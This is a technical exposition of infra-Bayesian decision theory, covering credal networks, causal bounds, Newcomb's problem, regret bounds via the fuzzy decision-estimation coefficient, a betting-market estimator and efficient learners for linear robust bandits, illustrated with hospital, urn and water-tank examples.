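Researchers in imprecise probability have a general method for calculating such ranges, which uses *credal networks*. A credal network is a causal or statistical diagram in which each variable has a credal set for every combination of values of its direct causes. The diagram with arrows from the infection to B and C, where the infection has a probability between 0.1 and 0.5, is a small credal network. *Structural Causal Models Are (Solvable by) Credal Networks* (Zaffalon, Antonucci and Cabañas, 2020) shows how to obtain a credal network from data and a *structural causal model*, in which equations determine each observed variable from its direct causes and from hidden variables. The observed frequencies place linear constraints on the probabilities of the hidden variables.

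The hospital illustrates how this works. Each patient belongs to one of four hidden types: those who recover either way, those who never recover, those who recover only with treatment and those who recover only without it. Doctors treated some patients of each type and not others, so there are eight groups of unknown size. The records fix four sums:

| Group in the records | Share of all patients | Hidden types it may contain |
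|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 0.27 | Recovers either way, or only with treatment |
| Treated, did not recover | 0.23 | Never recovers, or only without treatment |
| Untreated, recovered | 0.375 | Recovers either way, or only without treatment |
| Untreated, did not recover | 0.125 | Never recovers, or only with treatment |

To find the lowest recovery rate if everyone is treated, a computer minimizes the total share of patients who recover with treatment, subject to these sums. The answer is 0.27, and maximizing the same total gives 0.77.

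To model an action, Zaffalon and colleagues replace the equation for the treated variable with a constant, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. Standard algorithms for credal networks then return a single number if the effect is identifiable and an interval if it isn't. In infra-Bayesian terms, this turns a causal model and a set of records into the credal set *M*(*a*) for each action. When they tested the method on small, randomly generated models, the intervals averaged less than 0.1 wide. These intervals are much narrower than the hospital's, but in those tests they gave the method the correct equations.

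The method can also start from a causal graph alone, by listing every possible equation, as the four types do for the hospital, but it still relies on the graph. If the designer wrongly leaves out the hidden common cause of treatment and recovery, the calculation returns the single values 0.54 and 0.75 rather than intervals. If the designer includes a common cause that doesn't exist, the interval is wider than necessary but still contains the truth. When in doubt about a hidden common cause, it is therefore safer to include it.

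Adding causes makes the calculation harder because the number of unknowns grows exponentially, and independent hidden causes introduce products of probabilities, which a linear program cannot handle. In *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, Bellot (2026) considers graphs in which each group of confounded variables has at most two hidden causes, and proves exactly when a single linear program gives the narrowest valid bounds. These conditions can be checked on the graph.

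### Must a robust agent learn a causal model?

So far the causal knowledge has come from the designer. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, argue that a sufficiently adaptable agent must have acquired such knowledge. In their setting, an agent observes part of its environment and makes a decision, whose value depends on the state of the environment. Then the environment shifts. Someone may fix a variable at some value, move it by a constant amount, or choose at random among several such changes. The agent knows what has changed but has no chance to practise. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent's decisions are optimal under all such shifts, one can use them to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence its utility, except in finely tuned cases.

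The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a forecaster earns 1 for correctly predicting whether an untreated patient will recover. In a ward where every patient is mild, 80 percent recover, so the forecaster predicts recovery. If an accident then rules out recovery for a fraction *q* of the patients, the best prediction changes when (1 − *q*) × 0.8 falls below one half, at *q* = 0.375. An observer who sees the forecaster switch there can calculate the 80 percent recovery rate. The same procedure in a ward of severe patients, with a fraction cured outright, gives a rate of 30 percent, so the observer learns how severity affects recovery from the predictions alone.

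A second theorem shows that if an agent is slightly worse than optimal, one can reconstruct an approximate model, which may lack some weak causal links. For small regret, the model's error grows in proportion to the regret. A third theorem shows the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret small under every shift.

Regret here means the shortfall against the best policy in each shifted environment, which is a stricter benchmark than the maximin value. Take a forecaster with the partial hypothesis that an untreated patient recovers with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8. Predicting recovery guarantees an expected score of 0.3 and predicting no recovery guarantees 0.2, so the forecaster predicts recovery in every ward. In a ward of severe patients, where the probability of recovery is 0.3, it scores 0.3. This matches the maximin value, but predicting no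 recovery would have scored 0.7. Because the forecaster never changes its prediction, an observer can't learn anything from it about the effect of severity.

The theorem therefore doesn't require an infra-Bayesian agent to learn a causal model, because the agent accepts a lower target than nearly optimal results under every shift. Achieving those results still requires causal knowledge. If the class contains an exact hypothesis for every ward, the two targets are the same, because the maximin value of an exact hypothesis is the best achievable reward. An agent with low regret against all of these hypotheses would eventually make nearly optimal predictions in every ward, and it would have learned the causal information from experience in each one. Richens and Everitt similarly say that when systems learn from data in several environments, the data must be enough to identify the causal model.

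Their assumptions limit how far the result extends. The agent must cope with shifts in every relevant variable, and its decision must not affect the environment. The second condition excludes the hospital, where the treatment changes the outcome, but they expect the theorems to hold without it because it mainly simplifies the proofs. The agent must also know which shift has occurred. This assumption makes the result stronger, because an agent that can manage without the information could also manage with it. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) deals with unknown shifts. Its agent has a causal model, treats each possible shift as an intervention on that model, and updates its beliefs about the shift and the current state together.

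### Environments that respond to the agent's policy

Trials correct the hospital's records because the agent's choice doesn't depend on severity. Trials fail to do this if the common cause is the agent's own *policy*, the rule or probabilities it uses to choose. People may adapt to what they expect a system to do, as drivers do around an autonomous car with a known driving style.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Aryal and colleagues used as a test. A transparent box contains 1 dollar. An opaque box contains 10 dollars if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

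| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 10 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | 11 | 1 |

Whatever the prediction, two-boxing earns 1 dollar more. But the predictor reads the agent's policy. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p* and the predictor has accuracy α, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The expected reward is then

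*p* × (20α − 11) + 11 − 10α

The expected payoff increases with *p* when α is above 0.55, so the best policy against such a predictor is to always one-box. With α = 1, always one-boxing earns 10 dollars and always two-boxing earns 1 dollar.

An agent that learns by comparing actions gets this wrong. Suppose it one-boxes 95 percent of the time and faces a predictor with α = 1. The opaque box is full in 95 percent of rounds, so one-boxing earns 9.50 dollars on average and two-boxing earns 10.50. The agent concludes that two-boxing is better and does it more often, so the box is full less often. Its policy influences both its action and the contents of the box, just as severity influenced both treatment and recovery. Trying another action for one round doesn't break this link. Aryal and colleagues cite a proof by Bell, Linsefors and others that agents which learn the values of actions can settle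 only on policies they have no incentive to leave once the environment has responded, which excludes always one-boxing.

A partial hypothesis about single actions doesn't solve the problem either. The hypothesis that any prediction is possible on any round is true, but it guarantees 0 dollars for one-boxing and 1 dollar for two-boxing. So an agent that applies the maximin rule to it takes both boxes, earns 1 dollar a round against the perfect predictor, and has no regret.

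Aryal and colleagues' agent did better because it evaluated policies instead of actions. It calculated the worst-case expected reward for each of a range of values of *p* and chose the value with the highest. It one-boxed when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below, which is optimal. It also found the best policies in some related games, including games in which the agent has to randomize.

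This shows that the agent can act on a correct description of how the environment responds to its policy, but not that it can learn one, since the researchers gave it the entire payoff table and the predictor's accuracy. They write that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". Because everything was known, each policy had a single expected reward, so the worst case played no part. An ordinary agent that maximized expected reward over policies would have made the same choices.

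Worst-case reasoning would matter if the agent did not know the predictor's accuracy, α. If α could be anything from 0.5 to 1, the maximin policy is to one-box with probability one half. The predictor then predicts one-boxing half the time whatever its accuracy, and the agent earns 5.50 dollars on average. If the agent knows that α is at least 0.6, the maximin policy is to always one-box, which earns at least 6 dollars on average. To learn the accuracy from experience, the agent would have to compare different policies over many rounds, because a single round reveals only one prediction.

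## Regret bounds when a partial hypothesis is true

A regret bound limits how much reward an agent can lose through such learning. Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds for partial hypotheses in general. Their agent plays *T* rounds with rewards between 0 and 1, and they measure its regret against the maximin value of a true hypothesis *M*, in the worst environment consistent with *M*. The maximin value is max *f*<sub>*M*</sub>, where *f*<sub>*M*</sub>(*a*) is the lowest expected reward that *M* allows for action *a*. An agent with low regret against every hypothesis in its class earns nearly the highest maximin value among the true ones. Because the credal sets stay the same from round to round, an early mistake never lowers the reward the agent can guarantee later, which rules out traps.

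### The choice of benchmark

An agent that nearly matches the best action in hindsight also matches or nearly matches the maximin value, which is a more lenient standard. Nearly matching the best action is feasible when there are few actions, and it requires no hypotheses. Kosoy notes in the thesis on imprecise bandits that algorithms for learning against an adversary achieve regret on the order of √(*nT*) with *n* actions and *T* rounds. For the two bets on the second urn and a million rounds, that is a regret of roughly 1,400 wins. If red always has a probability of 0.6, such an agent wins almost 60 percent of its bets, while the maximin value is only 40 percent.

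This fails when decisions come in long episodes. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, study games in which the moves of two players determine the rewards and the next state, and the learner never sees its opponent's moves. Their proof uses a game that works like a combination lock. In each episode the learner presses one of two buttons at each of *H* steps, and it gets the high reward only if every press is right. The code stays the same, but the opponent relabels the states at random in each episode, so the states look like coin tosses to the learner whether or not its presses were right. The learner can learn about the code only from the final reward, which makes finding the code as hard as a bandit problem with 2<sup>*H*</sup> actions.

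The best policy in hindsight follows the code from the first episode. Tian and colleagues prove that after *K* episodes, any learner's worst-case regret against it is at least on the order of

min(√(2<sup>*H*</sup>*K*), *K*)

With 30 steps, 2<sup>*H*</sup> is about a billion, so the average regret per episode cannot start to shrink until the learner has played on the order of a billion episodes. If regret is measured against the maximin value instead, a learner that presses buttons at random has no regret on the same lock. This is because the opponent could have changed the code at random in every episode, and then no policy would have done better than guessing.

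The difficulty comes from the opponent's control over the states. Tian and colleagues point out that a learner can achieve low regret against the best policy in hindsight if the transitions between states are fixed and the opponent chooses only the rewards.

Even where the hindsight benchmark is achievable, it can be the wrong one. It counts what another action would have earned under each round's actual conditions, but ignores how that action would have changed later rounds. For example, if the valve shuts after every use of mode A and opens after every use of mode B, an agent that always uses B keeps it open and succeeds 70 percent of the time. With the valve open, A would have succeeded 90 percent of the time, so the agent's hindsight regret is 0.2 per round. Among agents that choose A with a fixed probability, the only one with no hindsight regret uses A two thirds of the time and succeeds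 on just 63 percent of its attempts. Always using B already exceeds the maximin value of 0.6, so that benchmark gives an agent no reason to switch.

### The distance from a prediction to a hypothesis

To learn which hypotheses are true, the agent predicts what each action will lead to and compares its predictions with the credal sets. Appel and Kosoy measure the difference between two distributions by the *Hellinger distance*. For a finite number of outcomes *o*, its square is

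*D*²(μ, ν) = 1 − Σ<sub>*o*</sub> √(μ(*o*) × ν(*o*))

This distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no outcome in common. The distance from a prediction to a credal set is again the distance to its nearest member. The table gives some values for the hypothesis that red has probability between 0.7 and 0.9.

| Predicted probability of red | Nearest member of the credal set | Squared distance |
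|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.0211 |
| 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.0014 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

A prediction of 0.8 has distance zero even if the urn's true probability is 0.7, because 0.8 is consistent with the hypothesis.

### Trading reward for information

An agent with a reason to try the treatment in the hospital must still decide how many patients to treat. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) introduced a general tool for such decisions, the *decision-estimation coefficient*, and proved that it determines which problems a learner can solve with a reasonable amount of data. The theory covers ordinary hypotheses, which assign a single distribution to each action. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the coefficient as the value of a game in which the learner chooses probabilities for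 its actions and an opponent chooses a hypothesis. The learner tries to ensure that it either loses little reward under that hypothesis or learns a lot about it.

Suppose two hypotheses agree that 55 percent of untreated patients recover. The first does not constrain the recovery rate of treated patients, so its maximin value is 0.55. Under the second, between 65 and 75 percent of treated patients recover, so its maximin value is 0.65. After a few trials, the agent predicts that 50 percent of treated patients will recover.

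If the agent treats a share *p* of its patients, its expected reward is 0.55 − 0.05*p*. This is 0.05*p* less than the cautious hypothesis guarantees and 0.10 + 0.05*p* less than the hopeful one does. Only treated patients provide evidence about the hopeful hypothesis. For each one, the squared distance from the prediction of 0.5 to 0.65, the nearest value the hopeful hypothesis allows, is 0.0116, so the average over all patients is 0.0116*p*.

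Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, use a version with a sharp threshold. It counts only hypotheses whose average squared distance from the prediction is at most ε², since the agent could easily confuse these with its prediction. With ε = 0.01, the hopeful hypothesis stops counting once the agent treats about 0.9 percent of patients. Appel and Kosoy found that with partial hypotheses they could not bound the regret against hypotheses beyond the threshold. In their version, a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, but with half the weight. In the example, the agent then chooses *p* to minimize

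0.05*p* + 0.10 × ε² / (0.0116*p*)

The first term is the reward the agent expects to give up by treating patients. The second is the additional shortfall if the hopeful hypothesis is right, weighted by how easily the agent could have missed it. With ε = 0.01, the agent does best by treating 13 percent of patients, which gives a minimum of 0.013. For other small values of ε, the minimum is about 1.3ε.

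The general definition, which Appel and Kosoy call the *fuzzy* decision-estimation coefficient, is

dec(ε) = min over *p*, max over *w* of { E[max *f*<sub>*M*</sub> − *f*<sub>pred</sub>(*a*)] : E[*D*²(pred(*a*) → *M*(*a*))] ≤ ε² }

Here *p* gives the probabilities of the actions, and *w* gives the weights of the hypotheses, which add up to at most one. Both averages use *p* and *w*. *f*<sub>pred</sub>(*a*) is the reward the agent predicts for action *a*. The coefficient of a class is the largest value of this expression over all possible predictions.

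Appel and Kosoy prove that the coefficient stays the same if the agent may trade reward for information at a rate of γ units of reward per unit of squared distance, with the most favourable γ. In the hospital example with ε = 0.01, that rate is about 66.

### From estimates to decisions

*Estimations to Decisions* (E2D) is an algorithm that Foster, Kakade and colleagues designed around the coefficient and that Appel and Kosoy adapted. On each round, an estimator predicts the outcome of every action. E2D then finds the probabilities *p* that achieve the minimum in the coefficient's definition for this prediction, and draws an action from them. After observing the outcome, E2D discards every hypothesis whose total squared distance from the predictions so far exceeds a limit β. The hypothesis class determines how much the agent explores, so E2D doesn't need a separate schedule of experiments.

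The drawback is that the opponent in this game may choose any remaining hypothesis. *Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2024) argues that because the coefficient is a worst-case measure and E2D uses it to choose actions, a loose worst case can worsen actual performance as well as the bound. In the hospital, the agent keeps treating patients because of the hopeful hypothesis until it can discard that hypothesis, even if there is already considerable evidence against it.

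Appel and Kosoy's first theorem bounds the regret of E2D against any hypothesis in the class:

regret ≤ 2*T* × dec(ε) + α + 2*T*δ, where ε = √(β/*T*)

The number β limits the estimator's *inaccuracy*, the sum over all rounds of the expected squared distance from its prediction to a true hypothesis. The number α limits its *optimism*, the total amount by which it overestimates the agent's reward. Each limit fails with probability at most δ, and the last term covers those failures. The proof splits each round's regret into the gap between the maximin value and the predicted reward, which the coefficient controls, and the gap between the predicted and actual reward, which α controls.

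With exact hypotheses, an accurate estimator cannot overestimate the reward by much, because an accurate distribution gives an accurate expected reward. With partial hypotheses, it can. In an example by Appel and Kosoy, a true hypothesis guarantees that an action earns at least 0.7, the action always earns 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. Every prediction is within the credal set, so the inaccuracy is zero, but over a million rounds the overestimates add up to 100,000.

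Predicting the average of past outcomes doesn't solve this either. If an action succeeds on the first 500,000 rounds and fails on the next 500,000, the predictions add up to about 347,000 more than the total reward.

### A market for predictions

Appel and Kosoy's estimator, the *Robust Universal Estimator*, keeps both errors small by simulating a betting market, much like the one behind Kosoy's forecaster from 2017. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the total wealth of all bettors is one. Let μ be the market's prediction for the action the agent took, and ν the nearest distribution in the hypothesis's credal set. After the outcome *o*, the bettor's wealth becomes

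wealth × (√(ν(*o*)/μ(*o*)) + *D*²(μ, ν))

If the prediction is already in the credal set, μ and ν are the same and the bettor's wealth doesn't change. The bettor for the vacuous hypothesis therefore never wins or loses.

For each action, the market's prediction minimizes the wealth-weighted average squared distance to the credal sets. Suppose two bettors have equal wealth. One bets that the probability of red is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the other bets that it is between 0.7 and 0.9. The market then predicts red with probability 0.651. The table shows the factor by which each bettor's wealth changes after the draw.

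| Hypothesis | Nearest probability of red | After red | After black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.962 | 1.072 |
| Red between 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.038 | 0.928 |

In each column, one bettor gains exactly what the other loses. Appel and Kosoy prove that this always holds at the minimum, however many bettors there are, so total wealth never changes. That is what limits the inaccuracy. With *N* hypotheses, each bettor starts with a wealth of 1/(2*N*), and nobody can own more than everything, so no bettor's wealth can grow by more than a factor of 2*N*. The bettor for a true hypothesis tends to gain whenever the prediction is outside its credal set, and it gains faster the farther outside the prediction is. The squared distances can therefore add up to only so much:

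β = ln(2*N*/δ)

Bayesian updating with exact hypotheses has nearly the same bound.

A *pessimistic bettor* deals with optimism. It starts with almost half of the wealth and bets that the agent will earn less than the market predicts. After each round its wealth becomes

wealth × (1 + η × (predicted reward − actual reward))

where η is √(ln 2 / *T*), or about 0.0008 for a million rounds. If the market overestimated the reward by 0.1 on every round, this bettor's wealth would double in about 8,300 rounds and it would own everything. The market cannot keep making that mistake, and total optimism is at most

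α = √*T* × (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ)))

The pessimistic bettor also affects the predictions directly, because the quantity that the market minimizes includes η times the predicted reward, weighted by this bettor's wealth. When the credal sets leave room, the market picks a prediction near the low-reward end. If the only hypothesis is that red has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the market starts by predicting just under 0.4 for a bet on red and just over 0.6 for a bet on black. These are the worst cases that the maximin rule uses. (One more bettor, with a tiny amount of wealth, bets on a uniform distribution so that the formulas never divide by zero.)

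The LessWrong post announcing these results, *new paper infra bayesian decision estimation theory*, stresses their connection with logical induction, which Kosoy's 2017 proof also used. Unlike that proof, the new market gives a rate of convergence, for a class with finitely many hypotheses.

### The bound in numbers

If there are 1,000 hypotheses, a million rounds and a failure probability δ of 0.001, and the coefficient equals ε, then β = ln(2,000,000) ≈ 14.5 and ε = √(14.5/1,000,000) ≈ 0.0038.

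| Source of regret | Formula | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing actions | 2*T*ε | 7,600 |
| Optimism | α | 5,400 |
| Failure of the estimates | 2*T*δ | 2,000 |
| Total | | 15,000 |

The regret bound is 0.015 per round. If the best true hypothesis guarantees 0.6 per round, the agent earns at least 0.585 per round on average, whatever nature does within the limits of that hypothesis. With the same settings but only 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.13 per round. With only 100 rounds, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret, so it guarantees nothing.

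The number of hypotheses matters much less than the number of rounds. A designer unsure about ten yes-or-no questions of structure, such as whether a valve is stuck or an arrow is reversed, can include a hypothesis for each of the 1,024 combinations of answers. Twenty questions require about a million hypotheses, and thirty about a billion. The next table varies only the number of hypotheses.

| Hypotheses | Total regret at most | Per round |
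|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13,700 | 0.0137 |
| 1,000 | 15,000 | 0.0150 |
| 1,000,000 | 16,600 | 0.0166 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 18,000 | 0.0180 |

The estimation error grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so adding alternative structures increases it slowly. But the table assumes that the coefficient stays equal to ε, and a larger hypothesis class can have a larger coefficient.

Suppose there are *N* actions and, for each one, a hypothesis that it always succeeds, with the outcomes of the other actions left open. The market currently predicts that they all fail. Testing a hypothesis requires trying its action, and the agent can do no better than to try them all equally often. The coefficient for this prediction is *N*ε², up to a maximum of 1. With 1,000 actions that is 0.0145, almost four times ε, and the first term of the bound rises from 7,600 to 29,000. With a million actions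 the coefficient is 1 and the bound is useless. No theorem could do much better, since finding the one action that works may take a million attempts. Adding hypotheses raises the bound only a little if the agent can test them with actions it would take anyway, but a lot if each one needs its own experiment.

The market as described works only for a finite class, but a hypothesis often contains unknown real numbers, such as the expected number of trips from the suburb. In that case, Appel and Kosoy pick finitely many hypotheses so that every other one is close to one of them, and widen the chosen ones slightly. If a hypothesis in the original class is true, the widened version of the chosen hypothesis close to it is also true, so the market works as before. For the linear classes described next, β grows in proportion to the number of unknown parameters times the logarithm of *T*.

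### Linear bandits

The traffic lights and the patient with three symptoms belong to a family that Appel and Kosoy call *robust linear bandits*, in which equations containing the unknown parameters define the credal sets. Kosoy's 2024 thesis gave the first regret bound for this family, using a different algorithm. That algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data, picks the one with the highest maximin value, and repeats that hypothesis's best action until the average outcome can rule out a substantial part of the set. If the outcomes stay consistent with the chosen hypothesis, the agent earns about that maximin value, even if the hypothesis is false. Otherwise, the agent can use the outcomes to narrow the set.

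Ignoring logarithms, Kosoy's bound grows as *Z*²√*T* for *Z* parameters, while E2D achieves *Z*√*T*. With ten parameters, the factor multiplying √*T* falls from 100 to 10. The dependence on *T* cannot improve in general because, as Kosoy and Pathak point out, ordinary linear bandits are a special case, and every algorithm for them has worst-case regret at least of order √*T*. Kosoy proves that when there is a clear gap between hypotheses that recommend different actions, regret grows only as a power of the logarithm of *T*.

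The constants are much less encouraging than the rates. Appel and Kosoy's bound on the coefficient for this family is

16 × (1/*s* + 1) × *R* × √(*WZ*) × ε × ln(1/ε)

*W* is the number of equations, and *R* measures the scale of the parameters and is at least 1. *s* is at most 1 and shrinks as the solutions of the equations come closer to only touching the edge of the set of possible outcomes. When *s* is small, a small change in the equations can change the credal set a lot. Even with two parameters, two equations and the best possible values of *R* and *s*, the expression is 64ε ln(1/ε), which is about 1.4 at ε = 0.0038. No coefficient can exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing after a million rounds. The theorem shows how regret eventually grows, but it does not give a usable bound for a system with a realistic lifetime.

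### Robust Markov decision processes

The same method covers robust Markov decision processes if each episode counts as one round. These processes are equivalent to two-player games with nature as the opponent, for which Tian and colleagues had already proved a regret bound relative to the maximin value. That bound does not depend on how many moves the opponent has. Earlier bounds that grow as √*T* required the learner to see the opponent's moves. Appel and Kosoy consider that assumption unnatural for their purposes, and it would remove the reason for leaving a valve out of the model.

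For episodes of *H* steps with *S* states and *A* actions, the two bounds are as follows, without logarithms.

| | Regret after *T* episodes |
|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | *H*² × (*SAT*²)<sup>1/3</sup> |
| Appel and Kosoy | *H* × √(*S*³*AT*) |

One factor of *H* in the older bound comes only from scaling the rewards differently. With that factor removed, the new bound is smaller once *T* exceeds *S*<sup>7</sup>*A*, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions. In the same setting, after one million episodes, the older bound is 34,000*H* and the new one is 63,000*H*. The new bound is therefore better for very long runs, but the older one is often better for shorter runs, and its algorithm also runs efficiently.

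The proof of the new bound shows that an agent can compete with the best guaranteed plan without modeling the results of other actions. Appel and Kosoy replace each robust Markov decision process with a simplified version. For each step and state, the simplified version specifies one recommended action and a lower limit on the expected sum of that action's reward and a score for the next state. It places no constraints on the other actions. If the original hypothesis is true, so is the simplified one, and low regret against the simplified one implies low regret against the original.

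### How tight the bounds are

Foster, Kakade and colleagues proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds for ordinary hypotheses, but the lower bound for partial hypotheses is weaker. The table compares the two bounds for coefficients that shrink at different rates as ε falls, ignoring logarithms and the estimation error.

| Coefficient shrinks as | E2D's regret is at most | Every algorithm's worst-case regret is at least |
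|---|---|---|
| ε | *T*<sup>1/2</sup> | No result |
| ε<sup>1/2</sup> | *T*<sup>3/4</sup> | *T*<sup>1/2</sup> |
| ε<sup>1/3</sup> | *T*<sup>5/6</sup> | *T*<sup>3/4</sup> |

For a million rounds, the upper bound in the second row is about 32,000 and the lower bound is 1,000, again ignoring constants. Nobody knows where in this range the best possible algorithm's regret lies.

The bounds do settle the coarser question of whether a class is learnable, meaning that some algorithm keeps its regret below a constant times *T*<sup>*q*</sup> for some *q* less than one. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and an estimator has errors that grow more slowly than *T*, then E2D learns the class. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class.

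### Agnostic learning

All of these bounds require a true hypothesis, but bounds for an agnostic learner, which competes only with a given set of policies, do not. The guarantee for the two bets on the urn was of this kind, so it holds even if the probability of red is 0.95, which would make both earlier hypotheses about the urn false.

The trouble is that agnostic guarantees rarely extend to large problems. Kosoy and Pathak list what researchers have found in several fields:

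- In supervised learning, some natural problems are easy if the class contains the truth and computationally intractable if it doesn't.
- In bandit problems, agnostic regret grows with the square root of the number of policies, and for infinite sets of policies impossibility results are easy to prove.
- In reinforcement learning, researchers know agnostic learners with feasible data requirements only for very simple problems.

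The combination lock is an extreme case, since it has 2<sup>*H*</sup> relevant policies and the lower bound contains the square root of that number.

*Smoothed* online learning restricts the adversary to distributions that do not concentrate too much on any outcome. These distributions form a credal set, and Kosoy and Pathak cite a proof that this restriction makes online learning as easy as learning from independent samples. The learner is still compared with the best hypothesis in hindsight. It knows the credal set in advance, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent has to find out which of many credal sets applies.

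In the traffic-light example, the controller sets four durations each day. If each is a whole number of seconds from 1 to 60, there are about 13 million settings. Since similar settings need not give similar results, an agnostic learner with regret on the order of √(*nT*) would need about 13 million days before its guarantee became meaningful. Kosoy's partial hypotheses connect the settings, because the same two expected numbers of trips determine the worst case for all of them. The regret bound then depends on the number of parameters, not the number of settings, although with constants like those above it would still take far too long to become meaningful in practice.

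## Which partial hypotheses can be learned efficiently

A regret bound is only useful if a computer can run the algorithm that achieves it. Appel and Kosoy bound their learner's regret but not its running time. Adding hypotheses may barely raise the regret bound, but a program that runs their market directly has to update every bettor's wealth each round. With one bettor for each combination of answers to thirty yes-or-no questions about structure, that is about a billion updates per round, and with forty questions it is about a trillion. An agent needs a large class to allow for many structural errors, so the classes that would protect it best may be too slow to use.

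Kosoy and Pathak looked for classes that a learner can handle without listing every hypothesis. They call a learner efficient if its running time is polynomial in *T* and in the size of the problem's description, and its regret is at most *T*<sup>1−α</sup> times a polynomial in that size, for some fixed α > 0. Requiring only that regret grow more slowly than *T* would be too weak, because an exponentially slow learner could meet that standard by postponing each long calculation until it was short relative to the number of rounds played.

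### Equations between actions and average outcomes

Their efficient learner works for *linear robust bandits*, a special case of the family in Kosoy's thesis. The action *x* and the outcome *y* are lists of numbers, and each lies in a ball of known size. (A ball is an interval in one dimension and a disc in two.) The reward is a linear function of the action plus a linear function of the outcome. A hypothesis is a set of equations

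*Cy* + *Bx* + *d* = 0

where the matrices *C* and *B* and the list *d* hold the unknown coefficients. The credal set for *x* contains every distribution whose mean outcome satisfies the equations.

The water tank fits this form if every round starts with the water at 60 degrees and the controller records two numbers, the warming *g* over the next minute and the room temperature *m*. With heater power *u*, the tank's formula becomes

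*g* − *a* × *u* − *c* × *m* + 60*c* = 0

The learner has to find *a* and *c*. The equation doesn't restrict how the room temperature changes, so the hypothesis with the right values of *a* and *c* is true by day and by night, and the controller doesn't need a model of the weather.

As in the earlier bounds for linear bandits, the solutions of the equations also have to cut through the set of outcomes and not just graze it. Formally, every solution *p* outside the ball must satisfy

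distance from *p* to the ball ≥ *S* × distance from *p* to the allowed means

for a fixed positive number *S*. Take a disc of radius 1 and an equation that fixes the first coordinate at *h* and leaves the second free. The allowed means then form a vertical segment.

| *h* | Range of the second coordinate | Largest possible *S* | Change in the range's lower end if *h* rises by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
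| 0 | −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.00005 |
| 0.6 | −0.8 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| 0.99 | −0.14 to 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Because errors in the estimated equation matter more near the edge, the regret bound grows roughly in proportion to 1/*S*².

### Learning with an ellipsoid

The learner combines the number 1, the action and the outcome into a single vector *w* = (1, *x*, *y*). If *y* is an allowed mean, the equations confine *w* to a flat subspace through the origin, and the learner has to find out enough about that subspace. Without noise this would be easy, because any vector outside the span of the earlier ones would reveal a new dimension. In the tank example, *w* has four entries and there is one equation, so the subspace has three dimensions and this could happen at most three times.

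With noise, no single outcome proves that a direction is allowed. Kosoy and Pathak's first learner instead keeps an ellipsoid around the origin, which is long in the directions it has evidence for and thin in the others. It repeats one action for a block of *n* rounds, as follows:

1. For each action, it treats the outcomes whose vectors lie inside the ellipsoid as the possible means.
2. If some action has no such outcome, it plays that action. Otherwise it plays the action whose worst such outcome has the highest reward.
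3. After the block it averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it stretches the ellipsoid to include it.

The ellipsoid starts as a tiny ball that contains no outcome for any action, so the learner has to try an action. After one block, the ellipsoid is long and thin, stretched towards a single pair of action and outcome. Most other actions still have no outcome inside it, and the learner tries one of those next.

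Because the ellipsoid leaves out directions that nature has not yet used, the worst cases inside it tend to look better than the true ones. This optimism does little harm. If a block's average stays inside the ellipsoid, the learner has earned at least the reward it counted on, which is no lower than the maximin value minus an error of order 1/√*n*. If the average falls outside, the block may have gone badly, but the ellipsoid's volume grows by at least a constant factor each time, so the number of such blocks grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Ignoring logarithms, regret is at most of order

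*n* + *T*/√*n*

The first term comes from the blocks with surprises and the second from noise in the other blocks. The best block length is *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, and the regret is then also of order *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. For a million rounds, each block lasts 10,000 rounds.

Blocks of that length are wasteful, because the first few outcomes may already show that the learner was wrong about an action. The second learner can stop early. It replaces the ellipsoid's boundary with a penalty *p*(*x*, *y*) that is small for familiar vectors and large for unfamiliar ones, and gives each action the score

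min over *y* in the ball of { *r*(*x*, *y*) + λ × *p*(*x*, *y*) }

with λ = √*T*. It repeats the action with the highest score and recalculates the average outcome after every round. The block ends when the number of rounds in it, multiplied by the penalty of the average, reaches 1. An average with a penalty of 0.5 ends the block after two rounds, while one with a penalty of 0.001 lets it run for a thousand. The learner then updates its penalty and gives longer blocks more weight, since their averages contain less noise.

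A surprise now adds at most on the order of √*T* to the regret, however long the block, and noise adds about 1/√*T* per round. Total regret is therefore of order √*T*. For a million rounds, the bound falls from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Kosoy and Pathak report that they proved the first bound mostly themselves, and that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement to √*T* when they gave it their notes.

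Either learner chooses the action that maximizes a minimum over outcomes. Convex duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, leaving a single maximization with quadratic constraints. A ball needs only one such constraint in any dimension, so the second learner's problem always has six constraints. An algorithm by Daniel Bienstock solves problems with a fixed number of quadratic constraints in polynomial time, to any desired accuracy.

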